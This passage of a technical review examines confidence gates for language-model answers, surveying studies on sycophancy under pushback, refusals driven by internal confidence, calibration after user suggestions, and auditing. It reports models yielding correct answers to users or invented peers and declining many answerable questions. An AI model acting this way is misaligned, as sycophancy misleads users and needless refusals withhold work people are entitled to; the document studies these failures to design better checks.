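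Agents may also need to remember more than one possibility. In *Belief Memory* (2026), an agent stores several competing conclusions about its surroundings, with a probability for each. When the researchers kept only the most likely conclusion, success on ALFWorld fell from 59.9% to 28.7%. This removed the alternatives as well as the probabilities, so losing the probabilities may explain only part of the drop. But a gate that reads one hidden score couldn't have supplied the missing alternatives.

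The estimates also have to be accurate. Ding and colleagues gave the trained agent worse estimates in the file task. When the small model's accuracy fell from 67% to 52%, the average reward fell to 0.251, below the 0.259 of the agent trained without any estimates. When the estimates put 95% on wrong options, the reward fell to 0.203, and the agent ran its code 2.3 times per task instead of 1.5. False confidence values also did harm in URAG, but there the model gave only one answer, whereas an agent can spend several steps on a plan based on a false estimate.

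Showing an agent a confidence estimate is therefore most likely to help when the estimate is reliable, adds information the agent doesn't already have, and affects a plan of several steps. An agent's own verbal confidence often fails the first two conditions. An operator can give the agent calibrated probabilities about its surroundings, such as how likely a file is to use tabs, but hide the gate's score for the agent's answer.

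## Pushback and advice with a stated accuracy

Language models often abandon a right answer when someone disagrees with it. Much of the case for hiding a gate's score rests on experiments in which a user, another model or a group of peers casts doubt on a model's answer. The models in these experiments never saw a gate's score, so the results support hiding it only if a low score affects a model the way criticism does.

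### Advice from an invented second model

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two numbers was the latitude of a given city. A second prompt described another language model, stated its accuracy on such questions (between 50% and 100%) and reported its answer. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also varied whether Gemma could see its own first answer or only "xx" in its place. They tested each of 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of these conditions. Kumaran and colleagues published a version of the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

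When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible. Averaged over all three kinds of advice, the rates were 32.5% and 13.1%. Without advice, Gemma never changed a visible first answer, but it changed a hidden one about 12% of the time (calculated from the averages) because it was in effect answering again with some randomness.

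The table shows how often each model changed its answer after opposing advice. The last column covers cases where the first answer was visible, and compares the model's final confidence in that answer with the ideal described below.

| Model | First answer hidden | First answer visible | Confidence compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 9 points too high |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 1 point too high |
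| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 25 points too low |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | Not available |

A program that shows a model its score would usually leave the model's answer in the context too, so the condition with the answer visible is the closer match. In that condition, GPT-4o changed its answer about twice as often as the other models.

### How far the advice should have moved the model

Following advice isn't sycophancy if the advice is good. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats factual sycophancy as moving towards a user's view by more than the evidence justifies, and uses Bayes' rule as the standard. Let $p$ be the model's confidence in its first answer and $r$ the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser picks the other option, the probability that the first answer is right becomes

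$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)r}.$$

Suppose that the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Then the result is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63.$$

The model should become less confident but keep its answer. If the adviser agrees, its confidence should rise to about 0.90.

The formula gives a result below one half exactly when $p$ is less than $r$, so the model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found, across nine models, that the more competent a model already was on a question, the more reliable a source had to be to help.

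Gemma switched answers far too readily. Kumaran and colleagues calculated its initial confidence from its token probabilities and kept that number out of the prompt. With the first answer hidden, Gemma should ideally have switched only when its confidence was below 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 for advisers with 50%, 60% and 70% accuracy. Its rate of switching fell below one half only when its confidence reached 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96. An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss, yet Gemma switched most of the time on its advice even when its own confidence was 0.7.

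In the same condition, Gemma's final confidence in its first answer averaged 30 points below the ideal. Kumaran and colleagues also report that opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as the ideal, and supporting advice 1.10 times as far. The 2.58 ratio is less reliable than the 30-point gap, because the ideal change is zero when the adviser's accuracy is 50% and very small for some other answers. The ideal also assumes that the two models make their mistakes independently, although the prompt said the adviser had been trained on the same dataset.

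Gemma switched more often when the stated accuracy was higher, but smaller models may hardly use it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added a predictor's suggestion to four-option questions and stated how accurate the predictor was. A predictor with 25% accuracy does no better than chance, and one with 0% accuracy is always wrong, so its suggestion should rule an option out. Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B became more likely to choose the suggested option in both cases. They became less likely to choose an option when the prompt said outright that it was not the answer.

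### Why a visible first answer resists advice

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was simply copying the letter it saw. They asked it to pick the even number out of two, a task it could hardly fail, and sometimes displayed a wrong letter as its first answer. Gemma changed 74.5% of the wrong letters and 8.8% of the right ones, so its answers still depended on the question.

Kumaran and colleagues then returned to the latitude questions and told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size and unknown accuracy. Seeing the answer no longer made Gemma less likely to change it. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. They conclude that the model favours an answer because it gave that answer itself.

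Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, got a different result with Qwen3.5-27B. Replaying a correct worked answer before bad advice protected the model about equally well whether the prompt attributed that answer to the model or to another participant. The replay included the reasoning, whereas Gemma got only an answer letter, so the results may differ because an argument persuades a model regardless of who wrote it.

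When Qwen's first answer was wrong and it was given only a brief note with the right answer, it corrected itself 80% of the time. Replaying its wrong worked answer before the note cut this to 23%. If a gate asks for a second attempt, leaving the first one in the context therefore makes the model less likely to abandon a right answer, but also less likely to correct a wrong one.

### Yielding when certain and when in doubt

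A model has more reason to accept a suggestion when it doesn't know the answer. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a test called MUSE to distinguish this from giving in when the model is certain. They asked a model each ten-option question 100 times, or 50 times for GPT-5.4, and computed the entropy of its choices. If the model always chose the same option, they counted it as certain. They then gave it four of the options, let it choose one, and asked it to decide between that choice and a fifth option.

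The next table shows how often models switched to the new option. The averages cover seven models.

| Questions | Average, certain | Average, in doubt | Llama 3.3 70B, certain → in doubt | GPT-5.4, certain → in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 24.9% → 48.2% | 16.6% → 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 24.3% → 54.5% | 9.8% → 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 7.0% → 77.2% | 5.5% → 21.9% |
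| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 10.0% → 53.6% | 13.9% → 29.9% |

Doubt raised the average switch rate by 10.6 to 27.5 points. The largest increase, 70.2 points for Llama on economics, is less reliable because Llama was in doubt on only about 35 of the 844 questions, a count inferred from the published rates. But Olmo 3.1 32B switched about equally often on business and treatment questions whether or not it was in doubt.

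Some of the extra switching may have been ordinary reconsideration, since an uncertain model could have already chosen the new option in some of the earlier samples. In a separate test, models switched more often when they had found the new option plausible. They also tended to switch more when the prompt attributed the suggestion to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists.

MUSE can't show whether yielding ever helps, because the new option was always wrong. A switch could only turn a right answer into a wrong one or replace one wrong answer with another.

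### Peers who are right and peers who are wrong

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) measured how often models abandon right answers and correct wrong ones after seeing other answers. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, read the answers of six invented peers and answered again. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. When all six agreed on a wrong answer, models gave up 62.9% of their right first answers, up from 15.6% in the baseline. When all six agreed on the right answer, models corrected 51.5% of their wrong first answers, up from 32.7%.

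Qu and colleagues note that the peers gave no reasons, and that questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, which would limit how much peers with the right answer could help. The baseline also favours their conclusion, because the right answer already had more votes than any other, so corrections started from a higher level and had less room to rise. With Qwen2.5-7B, unanimous peers overturned 95.5% of right answers and corrected 98.2% of wrong ones, so that model was about as easy to correct as to mislead. The other three models gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

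Asking the models to reason step by step made them less likely to change their answers, whether their peers were right or wrong. It lowered the share of right answers lost to wrong peers from 63.9% to 36.5%, and the share of wrong answers corrected by right peers from 52.7% to 32.5%. (These figures pool prompts with and without authority labels for the peers.) Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* that other methods against sycophancy, including training, often have the same drawback. An operator can't count on such methods to make a model ignore a misleading score while still responding to a useful one.

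### From criticism to a low score

The argument for hiding the score is that a model may treat a low score as criticism. A line such as "estimated confidence in this answer: 0.30" implies that the answer is probably wrong. On a two-option question, it also implies that the other option has a 0.70 probability of being right. If a model responds to this line as Gemma did to opposing advice, it will give up too many of its answers.

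A gate's score is low mainly when the model's samples disagree or its probabilities are spread over several answers. Gemma and most of the MUSE models switched answers most readily under those conditions. An operator who shows the model its score only when the score is low would therefore be casting doubt on an answer when the model is most likely to change it.

High scores would probably not make up for the damage, because supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence only slightly more than it should have. As in URAG, a score computed from the model's own probabilities may add no evidence, whereas a real adviser might have information the model lacks.

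The same data also provide an argument for showing the model its score. When Gemma could see its first answer and got no advice, its confidence in that answer was 21 points too high, and a low score might offset this bias. *BASIL* (2025) similarly reports that social pressure increased the error of models that already updated too far but usually reduced it in models that updated too little. A visible score could help a stubborn model in the same way, by happening to offset its bias.

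### Doubt that names no other answer

Kumaran's adviser, the new option in MUSE and the unanimous peers all pointed to a rival answer, which a low score does only when a question has two options. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tested how models respond to doubt that doesn't suggest another answer. They gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and replied to every answer, right or wrong, with "Are you sure?" or, in a separate run, "You are wrong!"

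These replies help if they correct more wrong answers than they spoil right ones. Let $p$ be the share of a group of answers that are right, $h$ the fraction of right answers the model then loses, and $b$ the fraction of wrong answers it corrects. The number of right answers rises when

$$b(1-p) > hp, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < \frac{b}{b+h}.$$

The table gives this break-even point for each model, calculated from the published counts. Expressing doubt about a group of answers helps only if the share of right answers in the group is below the break-even point.

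| Model | "Are you sure?": right answers lost, wrong ones corrected | Break-even | "You are wrong!": right answers lost, wrong ones corrected | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72 of 133, 6 of 67 | 0.14 | 30 of 133, 11 of 67 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 131, 10 of 69 | 0.68 | 93 of 131, 11 of 69 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 169, 7 of 31 | 0.95 | 14 of 169, 11 of 31 | 0.81 |
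| Llama 4 Scout | 6 of 73, 12 of 127 | 0.53 | 14 of 73, 18 of 127 | 0.42 |

Doubt alone can do harm. The 0.55 band of the earlier cost example has 88 right answers and 72 wrong ones. At the rates seen after "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 would lose about 48 of the right answers and correct about 6 of the wrong ones, while Gemini 3 Pro would lose one and correct 16. Showing a low score to a model like Gemini 3 Pro could be an easy way to find mistakes.

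The calculation assumes that a model gives in to pushback equally often at every level of confidence. If a model abandons right answers more easily when its confidence is low, as MUSE suggests, the true break-even points for low-scoring answers may be lower. Some counts are also small, and Saadat and Nemzer didn't include a run that simply asked the question again. The wording of the pushback had a large effect, but its direction varied by model. GPT-5.2 abandoned more right answers after the mild question, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned ten times as many after the blunt contradiction as after the mild question.

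Qu and colleagues also tested the models with six peers who all said they were unsure. The models changed 25.3% of their answers on average, even though the peers offered no alternative. The models' stated confidence fell by 2.93 points on a scale from 1 to 10, a larger drop than when some or all of the peers gave answers. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B changed about 44% of their answers, while the other two models changed less than 10%.

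### How closely a displayed score resembles criticism

Llama-3.1-8B was used both in a peer-pressure test and in most of Nguyen and colleagues' URAG tests, so the results can be roughly compared. The model gave up about 80% of its right answers when six peers agreed on a wrong one. When URAG showed it false confidence values that favoured another option, it followed them on perhaps 6% to 16% of questions. The questions and prompts differed, and URAG presented the values as the model's own earlier confidence rather than someone else's opinion. Still, the gap suggests that peer-pressure results can greatly overstate the effect of a displayed number.

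A score that the prompt attributes to an outside evaluator might have more influence. Ni put short notes naming a wrong answer in Qwen's prompt, on questions that Qwen otherwise got wrong about 1% of the time. The error rate was 10.9% when the note was in the system message, where an operator's standing instructions go, and 21.7% when it came after the answer options, just before the model replied. Naming the organiser of the session or a professor as the source, instead of another participant, raised the error rate by at least 10 percentage points. A gate's message would probably come late in the prompt and carry the operator's authority, both of which made Ni's notes more harmful. However, a score usually wouldn't name an answer as those notes did.

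Qwen3.5-27B may also be unusually compliant. Ni cites a test by Kumar and Chopra (2026) in which a note from a "verified source" made it abandon 45% of its correct answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned under 1%. An operator therefore has to measure $h$ and $b$ for the model in use, with the exact message the model would see and answers already marked right or wrong. If the break-even point is 0.14, showing the model every score below 0.5 would probably spoil more answers than it corrected, and the gate should send those answers to a check without telling the model why.

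## What hiding the score does not fix

Hiding the score keeps the model from reacting to it, but the model still acts on its own internal signals of confidence and may decline a question before the gate has an answer to score. Hiding the score also doesn't make it more accurate. If a user's mistaken suggestion or a false document has made the model confident in a wrong answer, the score may be high, and the gate will then deliver the answer.

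### How models decide to decline

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence governs refusals when the prompt contains no score. They gave four models 1,000 four-option questions adapted from SimpleQA. In the first phase, the models had to pick an option, and the researchers turned the probability of that option into a confidence score, which they calibrated on another 1,000 questions. In the second phase, the models received the same questions with a fifth option to decline. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

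GPT-4o declined to answer more often when its first-phase confidence had been low. An increase of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of a refusal by about 12 points. Confidence predicted refusals far better than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how closely Wikipedia text matched it. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o declined half the time at a confidence of about 77%, but the coefficients they give for confidence alone imply 56%, so the exact point is uncertain.

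The last column of the table comes from the published shares of right and wrong answers, which don't always match the percentages in the paper's text.

| Model | Right when it had to answer | Declined when allowed to | Right among the answers it then gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% |

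All four models gave up many right answers for a small gain in accuracy. GPT-4o got 637 questions right and 363 wrong when it had to answer, and 300 right and 134 wrong when it could decline. It therefore lost roughly 53% of its right answers to avoid 63% of its wrong ones. (The figures are rough because it changed some answers between the phases.)

A gate that used the first-phase confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.75, would probably have selected answers better than the models' own refusals did. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, delivering the 434 highest-scoring answers would have given an accuracy of about 82%. One reason for the difference may be that the models' refusals also follow verbal confidence, which is a weaker signal. The researchers asked for it in a separate pass, and it helped predict refusals in all four models even after controlling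 for token probabilities. But its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was only 0.53 to 0.60.

### Changing confidence inside the model

A correlation between confidence and refusals doesn't show that one causes the other, so Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's activations. They picked 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. On 25 of them, its answer had been far more probable than declining, and on the other 25 the two probabilities had been close. They took the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction that they could add to or subtract from the activations on 500 new questions.

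Subtracting it at full strength made Gemma decline 66.5% of the questions, and adding it made Gemma decline 7.0%, compared with about 28% normally. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell only from 59.2% with subtraction to 53.7% with addition.

The two groups of questions differed in how close Gemma was to declining as well as in how confident it was in its answer, so the added direction may have acted partly on refusal itself. The experiment shows that something inside the model controls refusals, but it shows less clearly that this is confidence alone. In either case, even if an operator hides every number, the model's refusals still depend on an internal state that the operator hasn't set.

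An instruction sets it only loosely. In the last phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to choose an answer, silently rate its chance of being right, and decline if that chance was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose. If $C$ is its first-phase confidence in percent, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or decline was about

$$T = 1.80\,C - 97.6.$$

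At 80% confidence, GPT-4o should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it declined half the time at a threshold of 46%. At 60% confidence, it declined half the time at a threshold of just 10%. The other models also declined too readily at 80% confidence. Gemma declined half the time at a threshold of 54%, Qwen at 67% and DeepSeek at 76%. The wording may have encouraged this, because it described declining as asking an all-knowing model for advice.

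### Calibrating on the answers that remain

When a model refuses some questions itself, the gate receives only the remaining answers, so the refusals change the mix of questions it handles. If the model refuses medical questions that it would mostly have answered correctly, a larger share of the remaining answers at the same score will be wrong. If it mostly refuses questions that it would have answered incorrectly, the error rate will fall and the old threshold will withhold more answers than necessary.

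The score can also change when the prompt lets the model decline. In the threshold test, GPT-4o's refusals had a correlation of −0.69 with its first-phase confidence and −0.91 with its confidence measured while the instruction and the option to decline were in the prompt. This later score already reflected the decision to answer or decline, so a calibration based on forced answers would not apply to it.

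An operator who lets the model decline should therefore calibrate the gate on the answers the model gives, with the same prompt used for customers' questions, and count the model's refusals against coverage. This takes many questions if the model declines often. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 5% requires at least 59 delivered answers, and a model that declines 82% of questions, as DeepSeek did, must receive about 330 questions to produce that many.

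The alternative is to tell the model never to decline and leave every refusal to the gate, as Moon did. In the first phase, GPT-4o had correctly answered roughly 60% of the questions it later declined, so this could recover many right answers. It works only if the model follows the instruction and the gate's score is good enough to replace the model's own judgment about when to decline.

### Scores after a user's suggestion

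A user who writes "I think the answer is B" can change both the answer and its score. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2025) measured the two effects separately in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*. In their main test, models predicted the outcomes of 800 unfinished conversations, such as whether both sides of a negotiation would be satisfied. Some prompts contained no suggested answer. Others contained a right or wrong one, sometimes with a statement that the user was about 20% or 80% sure.

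The accuracy of an estimate $\hat P$ that an answer is right can be measured by the Brier score, $(\hat P - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An estimate of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Sicilia and colleagues define the bias that suggestions cause as

$$\text{bias} = \text{average Brier score without suggestions} - \text{average Brier score with them}.$$

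A negative bias means that suggestions made the estimates worse. The next table gives the results for estimates based on token probabilities. The accuracy figures are averages over four models, which got 56% right without suggestions.

| Share of suggestions that were right | Accuracy with suggestions | Brier score without | Brier score with | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.286 | 0.186 | +0.099 |
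| 25% | 37% | 0.262 | 0.238 | +0.024 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.256 | 0.219 | +0.037 |
| 100% | 86% | 0.276 | 0.142 | +0.134 |

The bias was positive in every row, even where wrong suggestions had cut accuracy from 56% to 20%. Sicilia and colleagues explain that suggestions make the results more uniform, and uniform results are easier to predict. If 56% of answers are right, an estimate of 0.56 for every answer has a Brier score of 0.25. If 20% are right, an estimate of 0.20 for every answer has a score of 0.16, which is better because lower is better, although neither estimate separates right answers from wrong ones.

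Sicilia and colleagues also refitted the calibration for each row, so the estimates could adjust to how often those users were right. A gate calibrated on neutral questions could not adjust this way. If it still estimated 0.56 for every answer when only 20% were right, its Brier score would be 0.29. The positive bias is therefore weak evidence that a hidden score withstands suggestions in deployment, where the share of mistaken users is unknown and can change.

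### SyRoUP

To correct for suggestions, Sicilia and colleagues changed Platt scaling, a common calibration method that fits a logistic curve to answers already marked right or wrong. Their version, SyRoUP, fits a different curve for each kind of user message:

$$\ln\frac{\hat P}{1-\hat P} = (\beta + b_k) + (\alpha + a_k)\,Z.$$

Here $Z$ is the raw score, and $k$ indicates whether the user made no suggestion or made one with unstated, low or high confidence. Ordinary Platt scaling has only $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The extra terms let the same raw score become a probability of 0.7 after a neutral question and 0.4 after a low-confidence suggestion.

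Sicilia and colleagues compared the two methods by Brier skill score, the percentage by which an estimate's squared error is lower than that of always predicting the average accuracy. On the conversations, with token probabilities as the raw score, ordinary scaling scored −0.6% and SyRoUP 5.0% when users' stated confidence matched how often they were right. When users were right half the time regardless of the confidence they stated, the scores were −0.1% and 0.2%, a difference well within the variation between test runs. With verbal confidence as the raw score, SyRoUP did slightly worse than ordinary scaling for these users.

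So the correction is useful mainly when users know how reliable their own judgment is, and even then most of the uncertainty remains. It also does not take into account whether the model's answer matches the user's suggestion, which is easy to check. A program that recorded this could treat answers that agree with the user differently from answers that don't.

The gate needs the user's message to make this correction, because the model's explanation rarely reveals that the user's suggestion influenced the answer. When Sicilia and colleagues had people review explanations, only 1.5% mentioned the suggestion.

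### Confident answers from false documents

False documents can raise a model's confidence in a wrong answer. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write plausible but misleading passages for questions from two public datasets. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times with no passage, with a correct one and with a misleading one.

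With a misleading passage, the models often got all or nearly all of their 15 answers wrong. Zhou and colleagues looked at questions that a model answered mostly right without a passage and mostly wrong with the misleading one. The uncertainty they calculated from the model's raw token scores stayed low for the wrong answers, and was often lower than for the original right answers, even though the passage contradicted what the model had learned. They calculated it from the tokens with the least uncertainty in each answer, so a measure based on the most uncertain tokens might have given more warning.

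Zhou and colleagues prompted the models to answer strictly from the passage, so a confident answer was a reasonable report of what the passage said. The score can accurately measure whether the model has read its source correctly and still be useless for detecting that the source is false. Repeated sampling would probably fail too, because the same passage supplies the same wrong answer each time.

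A classifier trained on the model's activations might do better. Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers that mostly beat token probabilities and P(True), but they tested them only on questions without passages.

### Forecasts that nobody can make

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* tested twelve models on questions that had no answer yet, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could give a probability, search the web or decline, and the right choice was to decline. They gave a forecast in 6.5% of cases when they saw only the question, and in 54.0% when they also saw a panel of real market indicators. This is the 48-point change mentioned earlier. Even with the panel, the forecasts were on average only 7.7 points away from 50%.

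A separate test with fabricated evidence showed a smaller effect. The models gave forecasts in 24.5% of cases with a short panel, 37.6% with a full panel of real data and 36.8% with a full panel whose figures all came from other dates. Three Claude models accounted for most of the increase, rising from 1.4% to 40.3% with either full panel. Most of the other models either nearly always gave a forecast or never did.

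A gate based on the hidden probability could have stopped most of the forecasts in the first test. Withholding every forecast less than 15 points from 50% would have cut the share of cases with a delivered forecast from 54.0% to 7.5%. In a related test with six open models, a threshold on the models' stated advantage over chance separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 83.7% accuracy, compared with 67.9% for the models' own choices. The comparison favors the threshold because it was the best one for those same questions, but it suggests that the models answered some questions despite reporting little advantage over chance.

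Without any gate, a prompt instruction to decide first whether anyone could know the answer also reduced the models' forecasts from 54.0% of cases to 10.2%.

### Which gates would catch these errors

No study has tested the same set of gates on all three kinds of error, so the table gives the most likely results based on the experiments.

| Error | Threshold on the answer's own score | New score without the suggestion, passage or panel | Search of independent sources |
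|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer after a user's suggestion | Unreliable | Catches it if the scoring model knows the answer | Catches it if a source covers the question |
| Wrong answer from a false document | Usually misses it | Catches it if the scoring model knows the answer | Catches it unless the sources repeat the falsehood |
| Forecast of an unpredictable event | Stops most of them | Probably stops most of them | Cannot settle it before the event |

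A check against the retrieved document itself, such as HaluGate's, would probably not flag a claim copied from a false page.

### Scoring the answer in a fresh context

A program can remove a user's influence from the score by reading P(True) in a fresh conversation, as Moon's gate did, with only the question and the proposed answer included. The new prompt shouldn't say who wrote the answer, because in the latitude experiments Gemma defended an answer more firmly when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own.

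Asking for confidence in a separate pass doesn't necessarily produce a better score. When Kumaran and colleagues did this, the model's verbal confidence ranked answers less well than token probabilities did, though their prompt told the model that the answer was its own. The two scores correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, so a gate that combined them might do better than one that used either alone.

Removing the context can also remove good evidence. When every suggestion in the conversation test was right, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 62% to 93%. The suggestions had in effect supplied about 31 more right answers per 100 questions, and a copy of the model that hasn't seen them might reject many of those answers. If the gate sent all 31 to a check, it would run 31 checks without correcting an error. The program also has to separate opinions it can remove, such as "I think it's B", from facts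 it must keep, such as "my ticket is basic economy", and a model that rewrites the question may drop the wrong part.

Using a different model as the scorer helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found that all three of their models made confident errors when the passage was false, so a second model that reads the same passage will probably approve the answer. The forecasting models agreed with one another 90% of the time on the same case, although their forecasts were worse than a coin toss. A second model with its own search results would give more independent evidence, but it would need a search for every answer it scores.

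### Auditing confident answers

All of these methods can give high scores to some wrong answers, which the gate then delivers without a check. An operator can estimate how many there are only by checking some of the high-scoring answers anyway.

In the cost example, 5% of answers in the top band are wrong. Suppose a batch of misleading web pages raises this to 15%. If a person reviews 100 randomly chosen answers from the band and the operator investigates whenever 10 or more are wrong, the audit has about a 94% chance of detecting the change. If the error rate is still 5%, the chance of a false alarm is about 3%. At the example's prices, the reviews cost 200. At the 5% error rate they prevent about five errors, which saves about 50 in total, so the audit's net cost is about 150.

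Rare failures take more reviews to find. If 1% of confident answers repeat a user's mistake, a random audit of 100 answers has a 37% chance of including none of them, and the operator needs 299 reviews for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Auditing only the answers where the mistake is likely takes fewer reviews. Suppose that a tenth of confident answers agree with a user's suggestion and that all of these mistakes are among them. The error rate in that group is then 10%, and 29 reviews give the same 95% chance. The operator still needs some fully random reviews, because a targeted audit can't reveal kinds of failure that nobody expected.

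Reviewers need sources other than the document the model used, or they may confirm its errors. The audit should also cover questions the model declined. The program can resubmit a sample of these questions without the option to decline, and a person can check the answers. This shows how many right answers the model is withholding before they reach the gate.
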